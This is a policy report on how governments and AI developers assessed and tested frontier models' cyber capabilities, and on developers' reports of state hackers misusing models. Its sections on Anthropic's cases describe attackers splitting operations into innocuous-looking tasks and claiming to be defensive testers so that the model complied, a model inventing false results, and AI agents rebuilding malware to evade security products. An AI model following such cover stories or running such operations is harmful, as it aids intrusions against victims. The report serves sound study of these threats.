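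*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that July, listed four possible dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Three closely resemble the order's examples, and one of these, evading human control, has almost the same wording. The order omitted the fourth, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each person. The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the idea was familiar in the industry. The resemblance doesn't prove that the order's drafters worked from this paper or deliberately removed persuasion. The order's cyber example names the tasks of finding and exploiting flaws, which is more specific than the paper's "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities".

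In the reporting list, the phrase about influencing "real or virtual events" probably refers to tool use rather than persuasion, although it could also cover a propaganda campaign. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in July, covers biological weapons, cyber, "system interaction and tool use" and self-replication. The order follows the same sequence, with the phrase about events in place of tool use. The phrase also resembles the order's general definition of AI, which refers to decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". On this reading, companies had to report whether a model could act on the world through software, but did not have to report tests of whether it could change people's minds.

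The order dealt with deceptive content mainly in section 4.5, which required the Commerce Department to study ways to label AI-made material, detect it and trace its origin. Labels can help a reader judge a video or an article, but they don't measure how persuasive the model is. The order therefore treated hacking as an ability to be tested and persuasion as a problem with a model's output.

The existing national emergency over cyberattacks made it easy for the order to include hacking, but a lack of legal power does not explain well why it left out persuasion. In 2018, Trump had declared an emergency over foreign interference in elections in Executive Order 13848, which expressly mentioned covert propaganda. Biden's drafters could have relied on that emergency too, at least for foreign customers. The Defense Production Act was also broad enough to cover several kinds of danger at once.

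The proposed cloud regulation included disinformation under the heading of cyberattack. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* quotes a definition that lists generating or spreading disinformation among the ways a model could help a malicious cyber operation, along with choosing targets and controlling machines remotely. By September 2024, the department was publicly describing its other proposal, the reporting rule, in narrower terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) gave cyberattack and unconventional weapons as its examples of dangerous capabilities.

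The order did not immediately determine what developers tested. OpenAI's first safety framework, published two months later in December 2023, still tracked persuasion.

### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

Section 4.8 of the order required White House officials to draft a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the government's main contact for developers willing to have their models tested. The institute already had agreements with two American companies to examine major new models before and after release, according to the law firm Covington.

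The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would measure whether a model could help with offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The list did not include persuasion, though the institute could add other risks. Testing depended on the companies' cooperation, and the memorandum gave the institute no power to block a release.

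The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, separately had 120 days to develop a way of running rapid, classified tests of how far a model could accelerate offensive cyber operations if misused. The Energy Department had the same deadline to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. For chemical and biological threats, agencies only had to produce a roadmap for later classified tests, within 210 days.

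*Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes this as a division of labour, with the NSA responsible for cyber risks, Energy for nuclear and radiological risks, and Homeland Security for chemical and biological risks. No agency specialised in persuasion. This supports the idea that cyber stayed in frontier testing partly because powerful agencies already worked on it. The NSA had the staff, classified knowledge and motive to test models for hacking ability, and it would have wanted to know about useful new tools as well as new threats.

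Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to judge the work. Parrish and colleagues report that the American Civil Liberties Union complained that security agencies were being "left to police themselves". ITI, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the larger role for the AI Safety Institute.

### What survived the order's end

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The table shows the status of the main testing and reporting duties on that date. Deadlines are counted from the dates of the order and the memorandum.

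| Duty | Deadline | Position on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers report red-team results | 28 January 2024 | Commerce had run one compulsory survey; regular reports were only a proposal |
| Propose reports on foreigners' training runs | 28 January 2024 | Commerce had proposed the rule but not brought it into force |
| Issue guidance and start work on benchmarks | 26 July 2024 | NIST had published draft guidance on misuse |
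| Build the NSA's classified cyber tests | 21 February 2025 | Not yet due |
| Seek tests of at least two models before release | 22 April 2025 | Not yet due, though the institute had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 |

The survey was the clearest case of developers having to answer questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent it on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning dual-use models, and treated the replies as confidential. The bureau's proposed rule would have made this reporting quarterly. A company that was training a large enough model, or planned to within six months, would notify the bureau, receive questions and have 30 days to reply. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters.

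Neither regulation seems to have got beyond the proposal stage. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the quarterly rule as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*) and the cloud rule as unfinished in March 2025, after the order was revoked (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). The revocation left the Commerce Department without instructions to demand either kind of report.

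The older legal powers remained. The Defense Production Act is still law, so another president could order a similar survey. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the 2015 emergency for another year that March and noted that Trump had revoked Biden's AI order. Trump addressed AI and cyber again in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

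The testing institute survived, but its political purpose changed. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, but he kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers and its unclassified tests for national security risks. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The same three had come first, in the same order, in the list of risks that Biden's memorandum gave the institute. Lutnick did not name the fourth risk on that list, the danger of systems acting autonomously.

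## What security agencies forecast about AI and cyberattack, 2023 to 2025

In October 2024, Biden's memorandum gave the NSA a formal part in testing AI models. Britain had already brought in its intelligence officials in September 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a government team that soon became AISI, announced an advisory board with three national security officials. One was Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ intercepts communications and, through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helps the country defend its computers.

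### What the agencies could offer

GCHQ and the NSA already did much of the work that a cyber assessment needs. They tracked foreign hackers, so they knew what attackers were trying to do and what obstacles they faced. They employed people who could judge whether an exploit would work on a real network, and they had classified intelligence about attacks, which no AI company could collect for itself. The NSA makes much the same case on the web page of its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, citing its "deep technical expertise and extensive threat insights". The page is promotional, but probably no AI developer could have said the same in 2023.

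The British government had much less expertise in AI. When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, the science ministry employed one frontier AI researcher. The taskforce hired more from companies and universities, and asked the security firm Trail of Bits to study the cyber risks with it. Heidy Khlaaf, who led that work, had earlier run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex.

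The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. This is too strong for cyber tests in general, since anyone can score a capture-the-flag task without secret knowledge. The argument is more convincing for the next question, whether a model that solves such tasks would help a hostile state do something it can't already do.

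The same paper listed persuasion and large-scale disinformation, along with cybercrime, among the capabilities the institute would test. When the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) came out, the institute's first published tests covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Persuasion was not one of the four headings, though the institute still researches how AI could influence people's views.

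AISI's ties to the security agencies later grew closer. The AI Security Institute says its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, SC Media UK quoted Hogarth as saying it had focused on security "from the start". The 2023 paper only partly supports this, because it also committed the institute to testing for bias, privacy harms and psychological effects.

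The NSA set up an AI Security Center in September 2023. Clark (2023) reports in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* that the centre would develop evaluation methods and promote the safe adoption of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. General Paul Nakasone, the agency's director, was mainly worried about foreigners stealing or corrupting American AI. The tasks he announced did not include measuring how well a model could hack, so the 2024 memorandum gave the NSA a new kind of job.

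### The papers of autumn 2023

Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government published three papers on AI risk. The longest, *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper that outside academics reviewed and did not represent official policy. According to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, another drew on intelligence assessments. Hogarth later called publishing such material an "unusual step".

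That paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, judged that digital risks such as hacking and fraud were the most likely to appear by 2025 and would do the most harm. It expected AI to improve phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or deliver malware. It described experiments in using AI to find vulnerabilities as much less mature. It also judged that criminals would be less likely to succeed in creating new kinds of malware, and that AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025".

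The paper also forecast that manipulation and deception of the public would become as significant as the digital risks by 2025. Intelligence-based forecasting in 2023 ranked cyber risks first, but it gave no reason to stop testing for persuasion.

Janjeva, Harris and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts from government, universities, industry and civil society for *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a paper from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. They found that generative AI could significantly amplify digital, physical and political risks.

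### What "unlikely" means

British intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary for probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the scale, which the autumn 2023 paper had also printed:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
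| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The scale is supposed to make readers understand the words as the analyst meant them.

Readers who don't have the scale in front of them may still misread the forecasts. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, asked people to put numbers on common phrases and found that answers varied most for "realistic possibility". "Unlikely" can also mislead. The autumn 2023 paper called it unlikely that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, but on the scale that means a 25 to 35% chance, which is much more alarming than the word suggests.

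The government's guidance also describes a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence for how solid the evidence is behind a probability. Neither of the NCSC's two published assessments on AI, from 2024 and 2025, gives this rating, so readers cannot tell how much evidence supports a judgment that something is "highly likely".

### The assessment of January 2024

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024. The report drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. Its main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the two years to 2025, mostly by improving methods attackers already used.

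The assessment then estimated uplift for three groups of attackers at five stages of an attack. On its scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift" and below "significant uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, political hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
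| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving between machines inside a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Security agencies expected AI to help attackers mostly before or after a break-in. A language model could write a convincing email without the spelling mistakes that give many frauds away, and it could summarise stolen files to find the valuable ones. Novices would gain most from the email-writing. It would help them get into more accounts, which would probably increase ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment.

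The NCSC expected exploit-writing and vulnerability research to keep depending on human experts. It said AI might produce malware that existing filters would miss, but only if trained on good exploit data. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had collections of malware large enough for that training. Few bodies other than intelligence agencies that study such states can make that estimate, and outsiders have little way to check it.

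The assessment's text says that any uplift in exploits and malware was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable, but its table shows more uplift for novices than for organised criminals. The phrase "from a low base" may explain some of the difference, since a beginner can improve a lot and still be unskilled. Both claims were analysts' estimates, and the assessment describes no controlled trial.

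The forecast also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI". The NCSC warned that such a breakthrough could have serious implications for malware and zero-day exploits, and that the assumption needed regular review.

### The assessment of May 2025

Pat McFadden, a senior minister, presented the second assessment at the NCSC's annual conference and said it was being declassified, according to Tech Monitor. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* drew on the same mix of sources as the first assessment but dropped the table and reached different conclusions about where AI would matter most.

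The NCSC now considered it "highly likely" that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, work that the 2024 assessment had expected to remain mainly with human experts. It judged that attackers were almost certainly using AI for this already. Attackers were taking only days to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and AI would almost certainly shorten that further. By 2027, AI was highly likely to make skilled groups that could adapt or build their own models better at finding and using zero-days.

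The second assessment also paid more attention to who could defend themselves. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027. It expected some systems to keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large number to fall behind. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences did not improve fast enough. It also treated AI systems as targets, because companies were connecting them to their data and equipment. It warned that developers might rush out products before securing them.

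The NCSC was almost as cautious about full automation as the government had been in 2023. It called the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and said skilled hackers would need to stay involved, though they would automate parts of an attack, such as finding vulnerabilities or altering malware to avoid detection. The 2023 paper had applied "unlikely" to the automation of hacking in general, so the two probabilities aren't strictly comparable.

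The assumption that there would be no breakthrough had gone. Instead, the NCSC said that "technical surprise is likely".

The NCSC didn't explain why its view of exploit development had changed so much in sixteen months. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tells analysts to state how their key judgements differ from earlier published ones, but the 2025 assessment says only that it "builds on" its predecessor. The classified version may have said more.

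### How the forecasts turned out

The broadest judgement, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, is hard to check because nobody has a reliable count of attacks with and without AI. The NCSC (2024) reported in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase both, but the agency was confirming its own forecast.

The caution about advanced hacking held up well up to 2025. In AISI's tests, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. The 2023 models were therefore no substitute for an expert.

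The 2025 assessment was right to move vulnerability research to the top. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November 2026 major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, so the first large effect was that people found and fixed more flaws.

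Three weeks later the NCSC did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining software made for security testing with cheap open models. None of the weaknesses they used was new. This closely fits two of the agency's earlier judgements, that AI would mostly speed up existing methods and that most groups would adapt tools others had built.

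The forecast on full automation looks too cautious, at least about the technology. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for autonomous hacking in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, which had no human attacker behind it. Attackers had made less progress. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that state hackers had automated most of a spying campaign with its model, but people were still directing the campaign. The forecast's term "unlikely" also allows for up to a 35% chance, so one such event would not prove the forecast badly calibrated.

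The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) measurements also lagged behind AI progress. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, almost a sixfold increase a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. Analysts writing in early 2025 could hardly have predicted this from the data they had, though their warning about surprise was sound.

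The agencies shortened their timescales in 2026. In April, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warned that attackers could use newly found vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale than before. On 22 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of greater cyber risk within months, in what Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls a rare joint statement. The NCSC's next forecast, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028. On 1 December the agency announced what it called a major step change after two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test.

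### Do the agencies exaggerate?

A cyber-defence agency has an interest in emphasising cyber threats, because its budget and influence depend on how seriously ministers take them. Its most worrying evidence is also secret. The NCSC announced its chief executive's first major speech with a press release titled *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn*, which is what a sceptic would expect such an agency to publish.

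Sceptics have stronger grounds in the NCSC's press release for its January 2024 assessment, which was more confident than the assessment. The NCSC headed the release with a warning that AI would raise the global ransomware threat. In the assessment, it called a contribution to ransomware "likely", which means 55 to 75%, and expected AI to help very little with moving through a victim's network.

Another concern is that security agencies want to use AI themselves. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military and intelligence uses of AI, and considered those uses risky in themselves. The autumn 2023 paper had explicitly excluded military risks.

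The forecasts don't look exaggerated, however. In 2024 the NCSC told ministers that AI offered novices no help at one stage of an attack and organised criminals minimal help at two, which an agency trying to frighten them would hardly have said. Its clearest error, on automation, was to understate the threat. In November 2026, when it could have played up the rise in AI-assisted attacks, it pointed out that the attackers' tools gave them no new capability. Muncaster (2024), in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning*, welcomed the first assessment as a change from security vendors' warnings, which are hard to separate from hype.

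The fixed vocabulary also helps, because outsiders can use it to check an agency's forecasts afterwards even if they can't see the evidence. But it can't correct for an agency's choice of subject. The NCSC's job is to defend computers, and its 2025 assessment expressly excluded influence operations, so it gave ministers a forecast about hacking, with dates and probabilities, but none about persuasion.

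## Developers' reports of state hackers using their models, 2024 to 2026

Security agencies had to forecast how hackers would use AI, but the companies that build the models could observe some of that use directly because some of the hackers were their customers. On 14 February 2024, three weeks after the NCSC's first assessment, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups that had been using OpenAI's models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since published many more such reports. The earliest described hackers asking for translations and help with simple code. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its model had done most of the work in a spying campaign.

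### How a developer finds a hacker among its users

Some cases begin with a tip. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the company was tracking more than 300 hostile groups, including 160 state ones, and knew some of the servers they used. It gave OpenAI details of the activity it had seen on those servers, and OpenAI closed the accounts involved. Attribution is fairly easy here because investigators know whose servers they are watching before they read any prompts, but they can find only groups that somebody already tracks.

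In other cases, classifiers flag requests related to hacking, and investigators look for patterns across many requests. In the campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers' software often sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could. A single request is much harder to judge. The same attackers split their operation into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and claimed to work for a security firm doing defensive tests. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Cisco Talos, the research arm of a networking company, found that most of the attackers it examined only had to tell the model they had permission, and it complied.

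An account's phone number, internet address and history are also clues to who is using it, but all of them can mislead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes users who hid behind foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and reached the model through third parties. Others stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so that their activity appeared under the victim's name. One political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys.

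Each developer also sees only the use of its own models. If attackers download an open model and run it on their own machines, no developer has a record of what they do.

A developer can identify hackers without learning whether they work for a government. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. They collected material a state intelligence service would want, but they concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is unusual for foreign espionage. They might have been contractors, or students building a portfolio.

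### The five groups of February 2024

The first disclosure covered groups from four countries. The names are Microsoft's.

| Group | Linked to | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts; drafting phishing messages; understanding publicly known vulnerabilities |
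| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing messages; web and app code; ways for malware to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; debugging; text for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; looking up intelligence agencies; fixing code |

Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models, and no particularly new techniques. It compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to search engine queries, and reported that the model had refused the group's requests for malicious code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that its models gave only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what attackers could get from public tools without AI. Outside security experts had reached the same conclusion when they and OpenAI tested GPT-4. Similarly,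 the NCSC had just forecast that AI would help mainly with reconnaissance and phishing.

OpenAI went on to publish regular reports on hacking, propaganda and fraud. Google's findings were similar at first. Its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and propagandists, reported in January 2025 on misuse of the company's Gemini models. Sandra Joyce, the group's vice-president, later said the group had found that attackers used Gemini mostly to be more productive.

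### Anthropic's cases of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic described a case it had discovered in June. It called the case "vibe hacking", in which a person gives an AI agent a general goal and lets it work out the details. The attacker still directed this operation closely, and got into victims' networks through compromised remote-access connections.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported on 5 November that attackers were now deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. Joyce wrote more cautiously that they were "experimenting" with such malware.

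Eight days later, Anthropic published the best-known of these reports, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims.

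The attackers had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They chose a target, and several copies of the model then explored its network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. People approved the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimated that people made four to six such decisions in each campaign. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes checking its work.

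Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of requests that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures effort, and choosing the right target may take ten minutes but matter more than anything else in the operation. The figure also doesn't measure uplift. The group was well resourced and relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so it could presumably have broken into some of the same networks without AI, but more slowly or with more staff. In the terms Rodriguez and colleagues use, the case is better evidence of throughput uplift than of capability uplift.

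The model also produced false results, including passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its output. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The reports of 2026

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described faster reconnaissance, deception and malware development, but no breakthrough by state hackers. The May edition reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker was a criminal, though Chinese and North Korean state groups were also interested in using AI to find vulnerabilities.

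Anthropic's September report covered operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four of the main hacking cases.

| Who | Targets | What the model did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies (GTG-20006) | More than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and European governments, armed forces and drone makers | Helped at every stage, from phishing to sorting stolen data; a person made each targeting decision | Took email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
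| Chinese-speaking group (GTG-10007) | About 50 organisations worldwide | Searched for vulnerabilities around the clock and scouted government networks | Found several unknown flaws in a security product; stole student and citizen data |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters (GTG-50014) | Software providers and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Did nearly all the work in one theft that reached about 200 organisations | Took over a terabyte from one company and demanded a ransom |
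| A French-speaking activist (GTG-50029) | 42 organisations, including European parties, media and think tanks | Wrote tools and managed other agents that scouted targets and reviewed code | Got into at least 14 and published a searchable database of a movement's supporters |

The Russian operation probably has the most serious implications for defenders. Security companies normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the spies to write new versions. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for detection and rebuild the malware until security products no longer recognised it. Anthropic concluded that, at least in theory, a capable attacker could now rebuild malware faster than defenders could respond.

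Anthropic also found that small groups and individuals were running campaigns that until recently would have needed a skilled team. These campaigns are closer to capability uplift than the 2025 case, especially the one run by the activist, who worked alone. But Anthropic had no comparison group, so it could only estimate what these people would have achieved without the model.

A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. People also generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Some attackers found new vulnerabilities, but none of the operations depended on a wholly new kind of attack.

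Google published two more reports that autumn. In the first, a suspected criminal used AI agents to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Mitchell's *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (2026) described the move as incremental, without a sudden jump to full autonomy.

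Two months later Google reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that waited for software makers to publish patches, worked out which flaw each patch fixed and attacked automatically. It combined leading commercial models with others that the attackers ran themselves. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Google didn't name a group or a state. It attributed the attack to Russian speakers based on comments in the code, which are weak evidence because an attacker can plant them.

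The NCSC had called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The case Google reported nearly contradicts that forecast, but it is doubtful whether the attack counts as advanced. It used flaws that already had patches, and Google said such tools left obvious traces.

### Better models or better detection

In under two years, developers went from reporting that their models gave state hackers "limited" help to reporting that a model had carried out most of an operation. Developers also got better at finding misuse over that time, which could explain some of the change.

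The models' improvement was probably the main cause. Better detection could explain why more cases were found, but not how a model became capable of breaking into a company. The modest findings of 2024 matched tests of GPT-4, and AISI's tests, which don't depend on catching hackers, showed models' hacking skill rising steeply afterwards. Google also investigates break-ins through its incident-response unit, Mandiant, so it can find evidence of AI use on victims' and attackers' machines as well as in its own records.

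Some of the difference between the 2024 and 2025 reports probably arises because developers could see more of each attack. In early 2024, a hacker typically asked a chatbot a question and then did the work elsewhere. OpenAI could see a request for help with a script but not what the script was for, so it may have missed some of the harm. An agent like Claude Code runs the commands itself, so it can do much more for an attacker and gives its developer a far more complete record of the attack.

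The number of cases is a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, and that they aren't typical. It also found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. The September cases all involved weaker models, so they may understate what an attacker could do with the strongest ones. Anthropic may also have failed to detect misuse of the stronger models.

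### What outsiders can check

When security companies publish reports like these, they usually include technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses and digital fingerprints of their malware. Other defenders can then search their own networks for the same attackers, and independent researchers can test the company's conclusions. Anthropic's November 2025 report didn't include any indicators, name the victims, or set out the evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state, so readers couldn't check its central claims.

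Anthropic also overstated the model's speed in its summary, first reporting thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person, but the mistake made it harder to trust a report that outsiders couldn't check.

Anthropic said it had shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, and was publishing the case to help others improve their defences. The private sharing may well have been enough to protect the victims, but it did not help other researchers verify the account.

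The September 2026 report gave outsiders much more to check. It listed internet addresses, domains and malware names, and Microsoft had already published its own account of one of the Russian group's methods in July. Complaints continued anyway. The National (2026) quotes an X user who accused Anthropic of saying "more stuff that cannot be verified" and the media of repeating it. That would have been fair about the 2025 report, but it is too sweeping for this one. Outsiders still can't check Anthropic's estimates of how much the model contributed, though, because only Anthropic has the full records.

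Developers also have a commercial interest in these stories. A report that spies used a model to do the work of a whole team also advertises the model. Anthropic ended its 2025 report by urging security teams to use AI, and it justified continuing to release such models by calling Claude's abilities "crucial for cyber defense". But it also admitted that attackers had fooled the model with a simple cover story and that the model had invented results, neither of which is good publicity. A developer can also benefit from reporting that its models are of little use to hackers. That finding suited OpenAI in 2024, but few people seem to discount it for that reason.

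### Influence operations in the same reports

The developers' reports also describe influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) appeared in May, three months after the disclosure about hackers. Its *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published that October, covered both state-linked hackers and influence operations as threats in a year of many elections. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), published in February, described an operation, apparently from China, that produced anti-American articles in Spanish.

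The results of hacking are easier to establish than those of influence operations. A successful break-in leaves evidence such as stolen files. Investigators of an influence operation can count articles and readers but can rarely tell whether it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI found in May 2024 that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the influence operations it examined.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one (a single community on a single platform) to category six. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Hardly any real people seem to have responded, and Anthropic put the operation in category two. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic reached category four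 by writing pro-Russian material for a radio station. He reached more people because the station broadcast every day and local outlets carried its material. There is no sign that the model's writing was unusually persuasive.

The propaganda reaches few people partly because developers often detect an operation while its operators are still planning it, and close the accounts before it finds an audience. Once the material is published elsewhere, developers can no longer follow it themselves and have to rely on other people's research. The reports are therefore better evidence that propagandists use AI than that their propaganda fails.

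Recorded misuse also can't explain why OpenAI kept cyber and dropped persuasion in April 2025. The public evidence of misuse for hacking was also weak then. OpenAI had reported that its models gave limited help, and Google had found mostly productivity gains. The campaigns in which a model did most of the hacking gave developers a strong reason to keep testing for cyber, but they became public only later that year.

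## How developers and institutes built cyber tests, 2023 to 2025

By April 2025, when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category but kept cyber, developers already had two years of cyber test results. Hacking had proved easier to measure than many other dangerous abilities.

Google's hacking tests for its first Gemini models needed neither volunteers nor expert graders, unlike its tests for some other risks. According to *Gemini* (2023), the company measured hacking by giving the models a command line and a range of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). To measure persuasion, it ran studies in which people talked to the models one to one. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, experts graded the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions on each subject.

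Evaluators could take hacking tasks from decades of contests and score them automatically, an advantage that Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They could also reset the practice machine and give the next model the same task. They handled nothing dangerous, because the only vulnerability was one the task's author had planted.

In the first results, the most capable Gemini model solved various entry-level tasks, but all the models struggled with tasks that required longer exploration and planning.

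### Expert probing of GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, mainly from 13 fields that included law, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The cybersecurity experts, who worked under contract, tried to use the model to find vulnerabilities, write exploits and deceive people.

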